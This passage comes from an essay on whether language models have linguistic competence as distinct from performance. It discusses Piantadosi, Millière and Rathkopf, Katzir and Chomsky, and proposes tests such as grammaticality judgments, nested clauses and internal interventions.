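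Piantadosi makes the bolder claim that trained models are themselves theories of language. A physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square could write the force as α/r + (1 − α)/r² and find the α that best fits the measurements. A value near 1 would support the first theory and a value near 0 the second, so fitting a number amounts to choosing a theory. In Piantadosi's view, training a language model also amounts to choosing a theory of language, but by fitting billions of numbers.

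The comparison holds, but a model is fitted to text, with all its slips and abandoned sentences. The best theory of text is a theory of performance, and any competence would have to be a part of that theory that researchers still have to identify. Piantadosi lists the distinction between competence and performance among the principles that model builders succeeded without. They didn't need it to build a good predictor, but we need it to ask whether a model that fails at six layers of embedding has the rule.

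### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people with machines in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf build on his work but avoid speaking of a machine's "knowledge". They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it. They say researchers readily suspect that models perform well without competence, but seldom consider that a model may be competent and still perform badly.

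In one of their examples, an experimenter can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or can compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) adds that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can judge which sentences are grammatical, so that ability cannot be a condition for knowing a language.

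This weakens the evidence on Katzir's side that came from conversations with ChatGPT. Ziv and colleagues now say they know of no particular reason to think prompting gives access to a model's internal notion of correctness, if it has one. The objection also applies to Murphy and colleagues' test with the invented word "glart". Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer the test question, because the instructions leave open what kind of verb "glart" is. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the intended answer and noted the same ambiguity.

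An ability can also be present while something else in the network interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small transformer that learned a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers found that it had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still making it fail on new problems. It improved once further training had removed those answers. This is a clear case of competence behind poor performance in a machine, though in a far simpler domain than English.

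### One rule for people and another for machines

A linguist who blames people's failures on performance but counts a machine's failures against its competence needs a reason that does not assume the conclusion. Katzir's reason is that models have no division between knowledge and the resources for using it. But a model's weights stay fixed while the text it can reread grows, so in that respect the division is easier to see in a model than in a brain. The weights do not contain a separate list of rules, but nobody has found such a list in a brain either, and Christiansen thinks there isn't one.

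The other patterns that Ziv and colleagues list would be fairer evidence, because experimenters can look for them in both people and models. Models' accuracy on nested sentences does fall gradually with depth, but a learner that had merely seen fewer deep sentences might show the same decline. This pattern is therefore weak evidence of a hidden competence in people too. A more specific test would be whether a pronoun in the innermost clause helps models as it helps people.

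*Language Models as Models of Language* describes the opposite danger of judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability, for which the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation". If we overlook people's mistakes but expect models to be nearly perfect, models will fail a standard that people don't meet either. Researchers could fix this by either discounting some errors for both people and models or counting them for both.

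But success under "ideal conditions" doesn't always prove competence. Someone who knows no Finnish could translate a Finnish sentence given a dictionary, a grammar book and enough time. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by requiring a method that extends to new cases, which rules out a giant table of memorised sums. Just as importantly, Miller and Chomsky required that the help not include instruction. Scratch paper gives no instruction, but five worked examples in a prompt might. GPT-4's large gains from examples are therefore weaker evidence of a prior competence than Claude's gains from notes.

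Millière and Rathkopf don't require a machine's method to resemble a human one. That is reasonable for addition, where any correct method will do. Chomsky's criterion is stricter because a system has to assign the right structures to sentences, whatever steps it takes to find them. A system that paired every noun and verb correctly but assigned no structure to the whole sentence would be competent at the pairing task without knowing the language in Chomsky's sense.

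### What would change each side's mind

Katzir asks whether a model's failures go away when it has more time or memory, and some now do. Ziv and colleagues also want a notion of correctness distinct from likelihood, and Li and Kim have found a candidate. Li and Kim suggest checking whether ungrammatical sentences lack the signs of structure that grammatical ones produce inside the model. If so, the model would be rejecting sentences for the same reason a grammar does.

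Futrell and Mahowald say it would be informative to find that some structures cannot be learned from the amount of language a child hears. They would call it a striking victory for generative linguists if models had arrived at the machinery those linguists propose. Chomsky's position is harder to test with a successful model, since his complaint is that models succeed too easily. The relevant evidence would be a network that learns English easily and fails on languages that people cannot learn.

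An intervention inside a model could address the question of M more directly. In "The rat that the cats chase dies", researchers could change the model's internal record of "cats" from plural to singular, so that the model expects "chases" but still expects "dies" later. They could then make the same change to one noun in a sentence with four layers. If only the matching verb changes, the model is using the same mechanism at both depths. If the change has no effect or affects the wrong verbs, the model's success with notes probably comes from general reasoning.
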